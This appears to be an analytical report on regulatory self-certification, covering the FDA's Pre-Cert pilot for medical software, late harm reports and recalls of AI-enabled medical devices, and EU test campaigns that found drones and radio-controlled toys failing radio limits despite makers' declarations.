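The next step was to choose a review pathway for each product. The company would place the product in one of four risk types, using a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators.

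| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care, for example by triage | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Type IV | Type III | Type II |
| Serious | Type III | Type II | Type I |
| Non-serious | Type II | Type I | Type I |

Type I products from any certified company would go straight on sale. For Type IV, the FDA would review new products and major changes but not minor ones. For the types in between, Level 2 companies could skip some reviews that Level 1 companies could not. An FDA team would confirm each product's risk type, a check that European makers of self-classified health apps did not face.

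Products that still needed review would get a streamlined one. The FDA would look at what was specific to the product, including its clinical algorithm, evidence of clinical performance, hazards, security threats and labelling. It would not ask for documents showing that the company had a sound development process, because the appraisal would already have covered that.

Once a product was on sale, the company would track health outcomes, users' experience and the software's reliability and security, and send the FDA periodic summaries. In one example, software marks suspected disease on scans and the company tracks how often the radiologist disagrees with a mark. When disagreement rises, the company finds a defect and repairs it. That measure would catch false alarms but miss disease that both the software and the radiologist overlooked. The FDA planned to post basic facts about each product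 online, but not individual companies' indicator reports. Recurring patient problems, a major restructuring or a merger could trigger a new appraisal.

### What the FDA tested

The test plan depended on the hypothesis that an appraisal of a company's general excellence could replace some of the evidence about each product. The FDA wrote that if the two proved "highly correlated", this would support using appraisals to generate part of the evidence for authorising a product.

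The FDA first tested the streamlined review on past submissions. According to its mid-year update (FDA, 2019), staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on site visits and public comments, cut the submissions to the parts that the new review would keep, and gave experienced reviewers the summary and the shortened submissions. The reviewers generally reported that they could reach a regulatory decision, and the FDA concluded that the approach was feasible. The submissions were chosen at random from different product areas, according to *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019).

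This is much weaker support than that headline suggests. The exercise showed that reviewers felt they had enough information. It could not show whether excellent companies make better products, because the appraisal summary was a mock-up and did not describe the companies whose products were under review. A proper test of a lighter review would also include some products that a full review would reject, to see whether the lighter one lets them through. If 5% of submissions had a serious flaw, for example, a random sample of 20 would have about a 36% chance of containing none. The FDA's reports on the pilot do not give the number of submissions it used.

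The prospective test was better designed. The FDA appraised pilot companies and other volunteers, and for some of them it ran two reviews of the same new product. The traditional review alone determined whether the product could go on sale. In the other review, a separate team received the appraisal and a reduced version of the submission, and could ask to see more of the full submission if it found gaps. The first product was Pear's Somryst, an app that treats chronic insomnia.

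The FDA reported "several" appraisals by mid-2019, each lasting three to four days, and wrote that it had "confirmed" that they gave a comprehensive view of a company's capabilities. But that September Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, wrote in slides for other regulators that the results only suggested this, and that the FDA needed more appraisals "to reach firm conclusions" (Shuren, 2019, *U.S. FDA Update*). The next progress report, the FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), went back to "confirmed". It also disclosed that reviewers varied in which masked information they needed to reach an outcome comparable to that of an ordinary review.

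In the same report, the FDA announced a third kind of test, in which it would simulate a wide variety of scenarios to see how the four parts of the scheme worked together. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), contains no simulation results. It also omits how many prospective cases the agency completed and how often the two reviews agreed.

Even if the FDA had completed its test plan, the results might have shown little about whether the model worked. The agency intended to treat the model as confirmed once it stayed unchanged over multiple submissions, but a model can also stop changing because the staff using it have become comfortable with it.

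### The argument over legal authority

Commenters on an early draft asked whether the scheme needed new regulations. Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's digital health work, replied that the agency aimed to have it ready for testing under existing law in 2019, according to RAPS (2018), the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff.

That October, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, objected that the pilot relied on software standards and data gathered after sale to shorten or eliminate premarket review, and asked which legal powers allowed this. They supported modernising device review, according to *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018), from Warren's office, but insisted that any changes comply with current law and "not compromise public safety". An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency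 remained committed to oversight that ensures safe and effective products.

Under the fuller plan in the January 2019 regulatory framework, the FDA would use its existing De Novo route. A company would submit some of the required information during its appraisal and the rest with its product, so the FDA would still receive everything the law required. The agency could then write parts of the appraisal into the "special controls", the binding conditions for that type of device.

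The FDA replied to the senators in June 2019, calling the programme critical for smart oversight of a fast-changing field. The senators wrote back in October with 18 questions about the appraisals, the use of the De Novo pathway and the quality of the data collected after sale, MedTech Dive reported.

The senators were largely right about De Novo. In its final report, the FDA conceded that the scheme was "not practical to implement" under its current powers. Few products in the pilot were suitable for the De Novo route. Special controls apply to every later device of the same type, so controls set for one volunteer would also have bound competitors who never joined the pilot. The FDA also could not make participants provide more information than was already legally required. Participants volunteered a good deal of information, but in such different forms that the agency struggled to develop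 a consistent method from it.

In the FDA's defence, it had written in the working model that the full scheme might need new legislation, and one aim of the pilot was to find out which powers it lacked. But Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned the agency for years, said it had wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known it could not carry out, according to Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. He also worried that the FDA would now ask Congress for "unbridled power".

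Thompson also objected that appraisals favour established companies with plenty of data. He mostly represents such companies, which makes the complaint more credible. The FDA had created Level 1 partly to address this problem, though a start-up at that level would still have faced more reviews than an established company. Lawmakers and legal experts also complained of secrecy, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *FDA’s Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny*. The FDA's reports omit basic counts, which supports that complaint.

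### Measures of excellence without a link to safety

The pilot had a scientific problem that new legislation would not have solved. The FDA collected more than 250 indicators and metrics from companies, public comments and the literature. Many overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. The agency sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, failed updates and security. It did not publish any analysis of whether companies that scored well on these measures had safer products.

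In its test plan, the FDA treated the link between company and product as something to establish. Three years later, it was still assuming that link in its final report, which lists the idea that rigorous processes result in safe and effective software among the "fundamental premises" of the work.

This is partly because the FDA did not set criteria for the appraisals in advance. It wanted to learn from the companies before fixing the design. That was reasonable for early visits, but the agency acknowledged that the resulting appraisals were not specific enough to inform regulatory decisions adequately. In 2020 the FDA also found that companies had plenty of indicators of user experience and software performance, but it had trouble finding any that showed a benefit to patients' health.

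The agency's one fairly firm conclusion was that an appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it said it needed further work before it could identify any for which an appraisal alone would be enough. In the commentary *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, regulatory specialist Lenz (2022) suggested this may confirm that moderate-risk devices need premarket review however good the company is.

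High-level appraisal summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was certified, if they did not have to check the basis for it, or with a detailed report that they could study alongside the product. Lenz pointed out that writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the documents it was supposed to replace.

### Can good process stand in for evidence about the product?

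Certifying a company can take the place of reviewing each of its products for some kinds of failure. A company that tests every change automatically and tracks its defects will probably release fewer broken updates across all its products, and a regulator gains little by checking this product by product. But a disciplined team can build, test and maintain an app that rests on a mistaken clinical idea. Only evidence about that app, such as a comparison of its output with patients' actual diagnoses, will expose the mistake.

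How much a regulator loses by appraising companies instead of reviewing their products depends on how good its product reviews are. Suppose that 20% of ordinary companies' products have a serious flaw, compared with 10% of products from companies that pass an appraisal, and that product reviews never reject a sound product.

| Check before sale | Flawed share of products on sale if reviews catch 80% of flaws | Flawed share if reviews catch 50% |
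|---|---|---|
| Appraisal of the company only | 10% | 10% |
| Review of the product only | about 5% | about 11% |
| Both | about 2% | about 5% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why Pre-Cert was a defensible idea. Critics have long said that reviews under the 510(k) route are weak. If they are right, appraising companies could work about as well as reviewing products, with less effort. The pilot did not estimate any of the quantities in the table, so it could not show which column is closer to the truth.

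A product review describes one version of the software, so it becomes less informative as the software changes. An appraisal of the company should remain informative through many updates, but only while the company stays much the same. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, before the pilot ended. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its products, though neither event suggests that the companies' software was unsafe. The FDA listed mergers among the reasons to consider a new appraisal, and a bankrupt company cannot keep its promise to monitor a product for years.

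### Approving changes in advance

The FDA now addresses part of the speed problem more narrowly, by approving a plan for future changes along with the product. It suggested this approach for AI-enabled devices in a 2019 paper. Thompson preferred it to Pre-Cert and said in 2022 that the agency had already authorised several products this way under existing law. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, but did not create a route for certifying companies.

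The FDA issued its final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI-enabled software in December 2024. A company has to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for flagging possible strokes on brain scans might want to retrain it later on images from a new scanner. Its plan could specify the test images, the minimum share of strokes the new version must detect and the maximum rate of false alarms. If the retrained software meets those limits, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the company wants to make a change outside the plan, such as adding tumour detection, the advance approval does not apply.

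The company still runs the tests and judges the results, so this is self-certification on a small scale. Unlike in Pre-Cert, though, the FDA reviews the product first, and the company certifies each change against limits the FDA has accepted for that product. It is also much easier to prove that a company missed a numerical limit than that it lacks a proactive culture.

Such plans work only for changes that a company can foresee, so they don't help much with an unexpected fault. They can also be abused, because a company that tries many retrained versions on the same test images may eventually find one that passes by luck. The FDA can inspect the records later, but when the update reaches hospitals, the company may be the only one that knows how many versions failed.

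## Harm reports and recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. Once hospitals are using a device, though, the agency relies largely on the maker to report problems, much as NHTSA relies on carmakers to report crashes.

### What makers have to report

A device maker must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of becoming aware, from any source, that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to do so. The maker has to investigate each event, and its report must include anything it could learn by testing the device or contacting the hospital, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

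The deadline shrinks to five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. If a hospital suspects that a device caused a death, it must report the death to both the FDA and the maker, but it normally reports serious injuries only to the maker. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. More than 95% of the reports in the FDA's public database, MAUDE, come from makers, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The maker therefore collects most of the evidence against its own product and decides whether each complaint is serious enough to pass on.

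In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for harm reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. It said it would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. This should help people who search the database, but it doesn't address reports that makers file late or never file.

### Reports that the public could not see

For about two decades the FDA exempted some makers from filing individual public reports in MAUDE. Under "alternative summary reporting", these makers instead sent the agency a periodic spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped set up the scheme, said about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical. A spreadsheet made it easier to spot a new problem or a sudden increase in a known one.

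KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* brought the scheme to wider public attention in March 2019. Makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from 2016, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he then surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, told reporters he had never heard of the scheme.

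The FDA ended its summary reporting scheme in June 2019 and opened the old records. The agency counted more than six million reports under 108 exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA defended the scheme by saying that it covered well-understood problems, and that the agency had already published most of the summary data from 2017 onwards (RAPS). But the hidden records also included 176 deaths. The exemptions allowed makers to report certain deaths linked to older heart valves in summary form, but KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* found that 59 of the 176 were not eligible.

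The makers in this scheme had mostly given the FDA the information it asked for, so the FDA was largely responsible for the secrecy. The secrecy still benefited the makers, because a sales representative could show a surgeon a short list of public reports and leave out the rest. The scheme also shows that a raw count of reports is a poor measure of safety. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended, but the staples need not have become 11 times worse.

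A successor scheme, which covers 87% of device types, lets manufacturers summarise malfunctions quarterly, this time in the public database. One entry can represent many incidents, with the number given in a note, so counting entries understates the total. More than 60% of the AI-enabled devices in a recent recall study were eligible for the scheme.

### How late the reports arrive

The best evidence on how promptly manufacturers report adverse events covers medical devices in general, not only those with AI. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

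Makers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes 685,094 reports with missing or impossible dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of those came more than six months after the maker learned of the event.

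| Event | Reports | Demonstrably late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injuries | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunctions | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

Makers reported deaths somewhat more punctually than other events, but they were late more often with riskier devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk (class III) devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk (class I) devices.

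Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, so the FDA could address much of the problem by dealing with a few firms. All three are very large and presumably file many reports, so these percentages don't show that they filed a higher share of their reports late than their competitors did.

Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports in the study. Its maker had been filing other reports on time, then submitted all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told the Association of Health Care Journalists that such companies might be holding back information, "maybe not in a nefarious way" (AHCJ (2025)).

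Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports stemmed from a March 2020 inspection and were not delayed customer complaints. The company had gone back through 2 million service records, some from 2018, and found events it should have reported. If so, its figures are poor partly because it searched thoroughly, and a competitor that never checked its old service records would look more punctual. Tesla similarly blamed its late crash reports on a fault in its data collection. But Becton Dickinson already had those records, and a company that screens them only after an inspection isn't reporting candidly, even if it hid nothing on purpose.

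Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports about the problem before it notified the FDA.

Report dates can't distinguish these cases. That would take internal records of who read a complaint and when, like the messages investigators obtained from Cruise. The makers also supply the dates, and they have an incentive to leave the field blank, because a company that honestly enters an old date looks worse in the study than one that enters none. Everhart and colleagues sensibly proposed making the date compulsory. They also wanted the FDA to send warning letters, follow them with penalties, and publish the names of the makers with the most late reports.

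The FDA may not have enough staff to monitor these devices after sale. It laid off about 180 people from its device centre in February 2025, though it later reinstated some of them. Everhart expected the cuts to fall mainly on this monitoring, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review products before sale.

### Which AI-enabled devices get recalled

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182.

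Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. In their survival analysis, which accounts for how long each device had been on the market, 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk was still highest in the first year.

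Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summary reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or patient data, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls and almost 99% of the recalled units.

Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell more units, and the analysis adjusted for clearance year and medical specialty but not for the number of units in use. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 scans, it will appear about ten times a year in a product that processes a million scans a year, but perhaps only once in 20 years in a start-up's product that processes 5,000 a year. Large companies may also have more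 staff looking for faults and more to lose by ignoring them, in which case a recall is partly a sign of honest monitoring.

The link between missing validation and recalls is more plausibly causal, but a newer study suggests it is weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls. As in the earlier data, the raw recall rate was lower for devices with a reported clinical performance study (2.6%) than for those without one (7.8%) or those for which the information was missing (7.2%).

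After accounting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information raised the rate of recall by 39%. The 95% interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase, so the data are compatible with no effect. They still listed missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real. Their statistical method also shrinks weak effects towards zero, so the estimate may be too low. A more precise estimate is difficult with only 43 recalled devices.

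Hardware was much more clearly associated with recalls. Devices that combined software with a machine had a recall rate about 4.5 times that of standalone software, and even the low end of the interval was nearly double. Recalls often have causes other than the AI. Examples from another study include a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. If listed companies are more likely to sell scanners and other machines, hardware could account for some of the difference between them and other companies.

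These findings don't show that standalone software is safer, because makers can often fix software through an ordinary update, and Lee and colleagues could not count updates that makers did not label as recalls. The two studies also don't independently confirm each other, since they drew on largely the same list of devices. Even so, Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices, while the other study found 43. Lee and colleagues searched about three months later and included 47 more devices, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Differences in how the researchers matched devices to recalls may also contribute.

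### What the public summaries leave out

Hospitals can read how well a device performed before clearance in the summary on the FDA's website. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Of these, 53% did not give a sample size and 95.5% did not describe the demographics of the people studied. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly identifies as having it, and 22% reported specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly identifies as not having it. Six devices had data from randomised trials.

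Researchers have also scored such gaps, as others have done for AI developers. One scheme awards a point for each of 17 kinds of information about a model and its performance, and the summaries of 1,012 devices averaged 3.3 points. Summaries published after the FDA issued good-practice principles in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher. Such a score measures only whether information is disclosed, so a device with mediocre sensitivity and a detailed summary can outscore an excellent device with a short one. The FDA may also have seen figures that the summary omits, but those don't help a hospital choosing between two products.

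Disclosure has improved unevenly. Lin, Jain and colleagues found that 19% of summaries from 2021 onwards assessed whether performance differed between groups such as men and women, up from 2.5% before. Over the same period, the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a summary with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only 16.7% reported a plan for future changes of the kind the FDA can now approve in advance.

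Evidence about patients' health is scarcer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. He linked 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. The title is a little too strong, because a search of this kind can miss studies that don't name the product. Lunde also counted only 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications, whereas Lin, Jain and colleagues found publications for 272 of their 691, most likely because Lunde counted only papers from the registered trials. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. For software that measures organ volume, a good comparison with expert measurements may be enough.

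### Why software failures rarely become reports

Lin, Jain and colleagues found 489 harm reports for their 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports concerned only 36 devices, and the other 655 had none. The recall data suggest that devices without reports don't necessarily work well, since 26 of the 40 recalled devices in the study had no harm report. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries as well as harm reports, and found no match in either for 22 of their 43 recalled devices.

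Some of these makers probably found the fault before it hurt anyone, which is how monitoring should work. Matching by product name also misses some reports. But a hospital that checked the public database for warnings would have found nothing about more than half of the devices that were later recalled.

*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* identified only 215 reports about standalone software among the 5.1 million in the database from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Much less medical AI was in use then, but the way reporting works would keep the number low anyway.

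A harm report is filed only if someone notices that something went wrong, suspects the device and tells the maker, and the maker agrees that the device may have contributed. This works reasonably well for a pump that stops. It works less well for software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, and another doctor finds the cancer a year later, the hospital will probably treat the case as a missed diagnosis rather than a device problem, because the radiologist signed the scan report. If the software has a sensitivity of 90%, the maker can also truthfully say that it misses one tumour in ten when it is working normally.

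Ren and colleagues found that usage problems, including failure to use software as its maker expected, had one of the strongest associations with recalls. They counted such problems for 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled. The estimate is very uncertain, and some of the safety notices they counted may have announced the recall itself. Usage problems may not be the user's fault. The summaries disclose so little that a doctor may have had no way to know that a tool was never tested on a certain kind of patient.

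The database's categories don't clearly separate AI errors from other faults. In raw counts from openFDA, the agency's public data service, about 157,000 reports from April to August 2026 are listed under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" and 11,850 under "Computer Software Problem". A wrong answer from an AI model could go under either heading, and a faulty glucose sensor could go under the first.

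A gradual loss of accuracy, known as drift, is even harder to report because there is no single event to report. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 people a year, of whom 100 have a tumour. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% after the hospital buys a new scanner, the number of missed tumours rises from about 10 to about 20. Each of those 20 cases looks like an ordinary miss. To detect the change, someone has to count the misses, which means finding out later which of the patients the software cleared were ill. In a small hospital with ten tumours a year, misses would rise from one to two, which could easily be chance.

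*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI tools, and another in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI did assess it. A manufacturer could detect drift much sooner than a single hospital could by pooling results from all its customers, but it often won't learn patients' final diagnoses unless hospitals send them. The reporting duty gives the manufacturer little reason to ask for them, because it covers deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and a slow decline in accuracy may not look like any of these.

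Everhart and colleagues favour active surveillance, in which researchers look for problems in insurance claims and health records instead of waiting for someone to report them. This works only if the records show which device a doctor used and, for AI, which version of the software.

The FDA has started to look for alternatives. In August 2026 it asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they go on sale (FDA (2026)). In November the safety nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the agency on tracking AI devices in hospitals, and was looking for hospitals to help develop a method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. This is good advice, but it is harder for small hospitals to follow than for large teaching hospitals,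 because they may have nobody to do the checking and too few patients for a decline in a device's performance to be noticeable.

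## Drones: what makers declared and what tests found

Harm reports about medical AI depend on someone noticing a failure and connecting it to the device. European authorities have checked drones more directly, by taking samples from the market, reading the documents and testing the hardware in a laboratory. They published both how many products they tested and how many failed, which is rare in the history of self-certification. US authorities rely more heavily on makers' declarations.

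### Seventy-nine drones in sixteen countries

In 2015, authorities in 16 European countries checked 79 drones against the EU's radio equipment law. ADCO R&TTE, the group in which national authorities coordinated such checks, reported the results in its *Report on the 7th Joint Cross-Border R&TTE Market Surveillance Campaign* (2015). The group chose drones partly because they transmit from the air, often sending live video, and so reach a much larger area than transmitters on the ground. A drone that transmits above its permitted power or outside its permitted frequencies can disturb many other devices.

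Makers had sold these drones under their own declarations of conformity. Each authority picked its own samples, so the selection wasn't random, although the group asked for a wide range of prices and origins. The authorities registered 115 drones but dropped 36, because some were unavailable and some tests ran past the deadline. About a quarter of the remaining 79 were toys, and 92% came from the Far East.

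The laboratories measured each drone against the standard its maker had named, in the version that applied when the drone went on sale. Where two standards could apply, they used the less strict one. Even so, 40 of the 79 drones (51%) broke the radio limits. Another check found faults in the paperwork or markings of 65 (82%), and 73 (92%) broke at least one requirement.

The 92% figure makes the market sound worse than it was, because it counts a badly drawn CE mark the same as a transmitter that interferes with other devices. For example, 23 drones had no batch or serial number, which makes a recall harder but doesn't affect how the drone works. The 51% figure is more worrying. The most common technical fault was spurious emissions, which are signals outside the device's intended band.

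Of the 79 drones, only 62 had a declaration of conformity, and 34 of those declarations were correct. The other 45 drones were on sale with a faulty declaration or none. Some makers did not list the standards they had applied. Others supplied a short declaration with an address for the full version, which was not there.

Authorities also asked for the test reports behind 48 of the declarations. They received documents for 32 and found 10 sets in order. They received none for the other 16, so they saw no evidence that anyone had tested those drones. Some of these makers probably signed the declaration without testing, but it is hard to say how many, because authorities often had to ask an importer, who may not have had the maker's file.

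At least one failure had a less suspicious explanation. A remote control with a CE mark had a declared power of 100 milliwatts, ten times the European limit, and its manufacturer admitted that it was the version approved for the United States. In other cases, the hardware was sold worldwide and the drone was running firmware for another region. A maker could have tested the European version properly and still shipped a product that did not match its declaration.

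### Did correct paperwork mean a compliant drone?

Checking documents is much cheaper than testing radios, so it would be useful if the documents showed which drones were likely to fail the radio tests. ADCO R&TTE did not publish how many drones failed both checks, but the number can be calculated from its totals. There were 65 paperwork failures and 40 radio failures, or 105 in total, but only 73 drones failed at least one check, so 32 failed both.

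| | Failed the radio test | Passed the radio test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty paperwork | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| Correct paperwork | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 39 | 79 |

About 8 of the 14 drones with correct paperwork failed the radio test (57%), compared with 32 of the 65 with faulty paperwork (49%). The drones with correct paperwork did no better, but they did not clearly do worse either, because if two of those eight had passed, their group would have had the lower failure rate. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true failure rate for drones with correct paperwork could plausibly have been anywhere from about 29% to 82%.

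The calculation assumes that the total of 73 includes only paperwork and radio failures. Authorities also checked the electrical safety of 14 drones, but the published results do not show how many failed. If three drones had failed only on electrical safety, then 5 of the 14 with correct paperwork would have failed the radio test, rather than eight. The assumption is probably right, because the breakdown by price lists only paperwork and radio failures beside the overall total. Even if it is wrong, the published totals mean that no more than eight drones with correct paperwork failed the radio test.

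Nothing in the data suggests that more expensive drones complied better. The failure rate on the radio test was 36% for drones under €100, 52% for those between €100 and €500, and 65% for those costing more. The last group contains only 23 drones, so its exact failure rate means little.

The most likely reason is that more expensive drones have more radios. About 80% of those costing €500 or more had a video link, compared with about 30% of the cheaper ones. Of the 39 aircraft that transmitted signals, 13 failed, compared with 5 of the 40 that only received them. Some authorities also observed that makers struggled when combining radio parts from different subcontractors, since one bad part makes the whole set noncompliant. The number of radios can't be the full explanation, because the handheld controllers failed more often than the aircraft.

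### Spain's drones and a later batch of toys

Spain ran its own market surveillance campaign from 2019 to 2021, which the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital describes in its *Informe sobre la campaña de vigilancia de mercado sobre equipos RPAS*. Inspectors took consumer drones from the distribution chain and sent them to an accredited laboratory. The ministry published only percentages. These fit a sample of roughly 12 to 15 drones, so each drone accounts for about seven or eight percentage points.

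Every drone had some formal fault, and 87% had faulty technical documentation. In laboratory tests, 40% failed a requirement on radio spectrum use or electromagnetic compatibility, the ability to work near other electronics without causing or suffering interference. The share was 51% in 2015, but the drop is not evidence of improvement because the sample was so small and the set of tests was different.

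In Spain's follow-up, 46% of the drones had minor faults, mostly in the documents, and makers or sellers corrected most of them. But technical faults were usually hard to fix. The ministry ordered 31% of the drones off the market, and sellers withdrew another 15%. If the sample was 13 drones, those last two figures correspond to four and two drones.

The ministry blamed the formal faults on ignorance, lack of interest or difficulty meeting the rules. Only lack of interest comes close to box-ticking. A small importer who has never heard of a required form needs different treatment from a company that ignores it. The ministry's first recommendation was an information campaign.

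Professional drones, the most capable machines in the study, got much less scrutiny. Makers often build them to order, so inspectors could not easily take samples. The ministry instead asked 20 makers and distributors for documents. Only 14% supplied a full declaration for the complete system of aircraft and control station. Most declarations covered only the radio module or another component, which is little evidence that the finished product complies. Most also did not identify the hardware or software version. The ministry imposed no corrective measures on this group.

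A more recent campaign covered radio-controlled toys, which fall under the same EU radio law as drones and often use similar radios. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) reports that 53 of 88 samples failed the laboratory test, 61 had faulty warnings, markings or instructions, and 71 failed at least one of the two checks. The toys cost €40 on average, and authorities bought two-thirds of them online.

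The same calculation gives a different result from the one for 2015. Of the 61 toys with faulty markings, 43 failed laboratory tests (70%), compared with 10 of the 27 with correct markings (37%). For these toys, faulty markings were a useful warning sign. An authority that tested only the toys with faulty markings would have caught 43 of the 53 failures.

The Commission's figures contain errors, so this result calls for some caution. Its breakdown by type of toy adds up to 69 laboratory failures, not 53, and 61 of 88 is 69%, not the 63% it printed. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, about 55 toys had faulty markings, and the failure rates become roughly 67% and 48%. The gap is then much smaller, though still in the same direction.

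Both campaigns showed that a product can have correct documents and still not comply. More than a third of the toys with correct markings failed, as did about half of the comparable drones. Faulty documents may still help an authority decide what to test first.

By June 2026, authorities had banned sales of 22 of the 71 toys that failed and asked for changes to seven others. Their investigations were continuing.

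### Which drones a maker may declare alone

None of these campaigns examined how well a drone flies. The EU covers that in a separate regulation, which sorts drones into classes C0 to C6 and requires each drone to carry a class label. The class affects where the owner may fly. A C0 drone must weigh less than 250 grams, fly no faster than 19 metres per second and climb no more than 120 metres above its take-off point, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*. C1 drones can weigh up to 900 grams, but they must broadcast an identity signal and be able to load a map of restricted zones.

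The regulation, as consolidated by the European Commission (2025), allows makers to declare conformity alone for C0, C4, C5 and C6 drones and for add-on identification modules. For C1, C2 and C3 drones, EASA explains that a notified body must either examine the design and a specimen or assess the maker's whole quality system.

C4 drones can be much heavier than C1 drones, so weight does not explain this division. C4 drones are also simpler, because the rules allow them no automatic flight features beyond stabilisation. Makers of C5 and C6 drones must inform the national authority when they put a new model on sale, so the authority at least knows which models to check.

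A maker that declares conformity on its own must also have applied the official harmonised standards where these exist. Read literally, this condition has no effect on requirements without a standard, and for a long time hardly any requirements had one. Labels became mandatory at the beginning of 2024, according to EASA's *Reminder*, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Unmanned aircraft systems* page still listed only one standard with official status, on remote identification.

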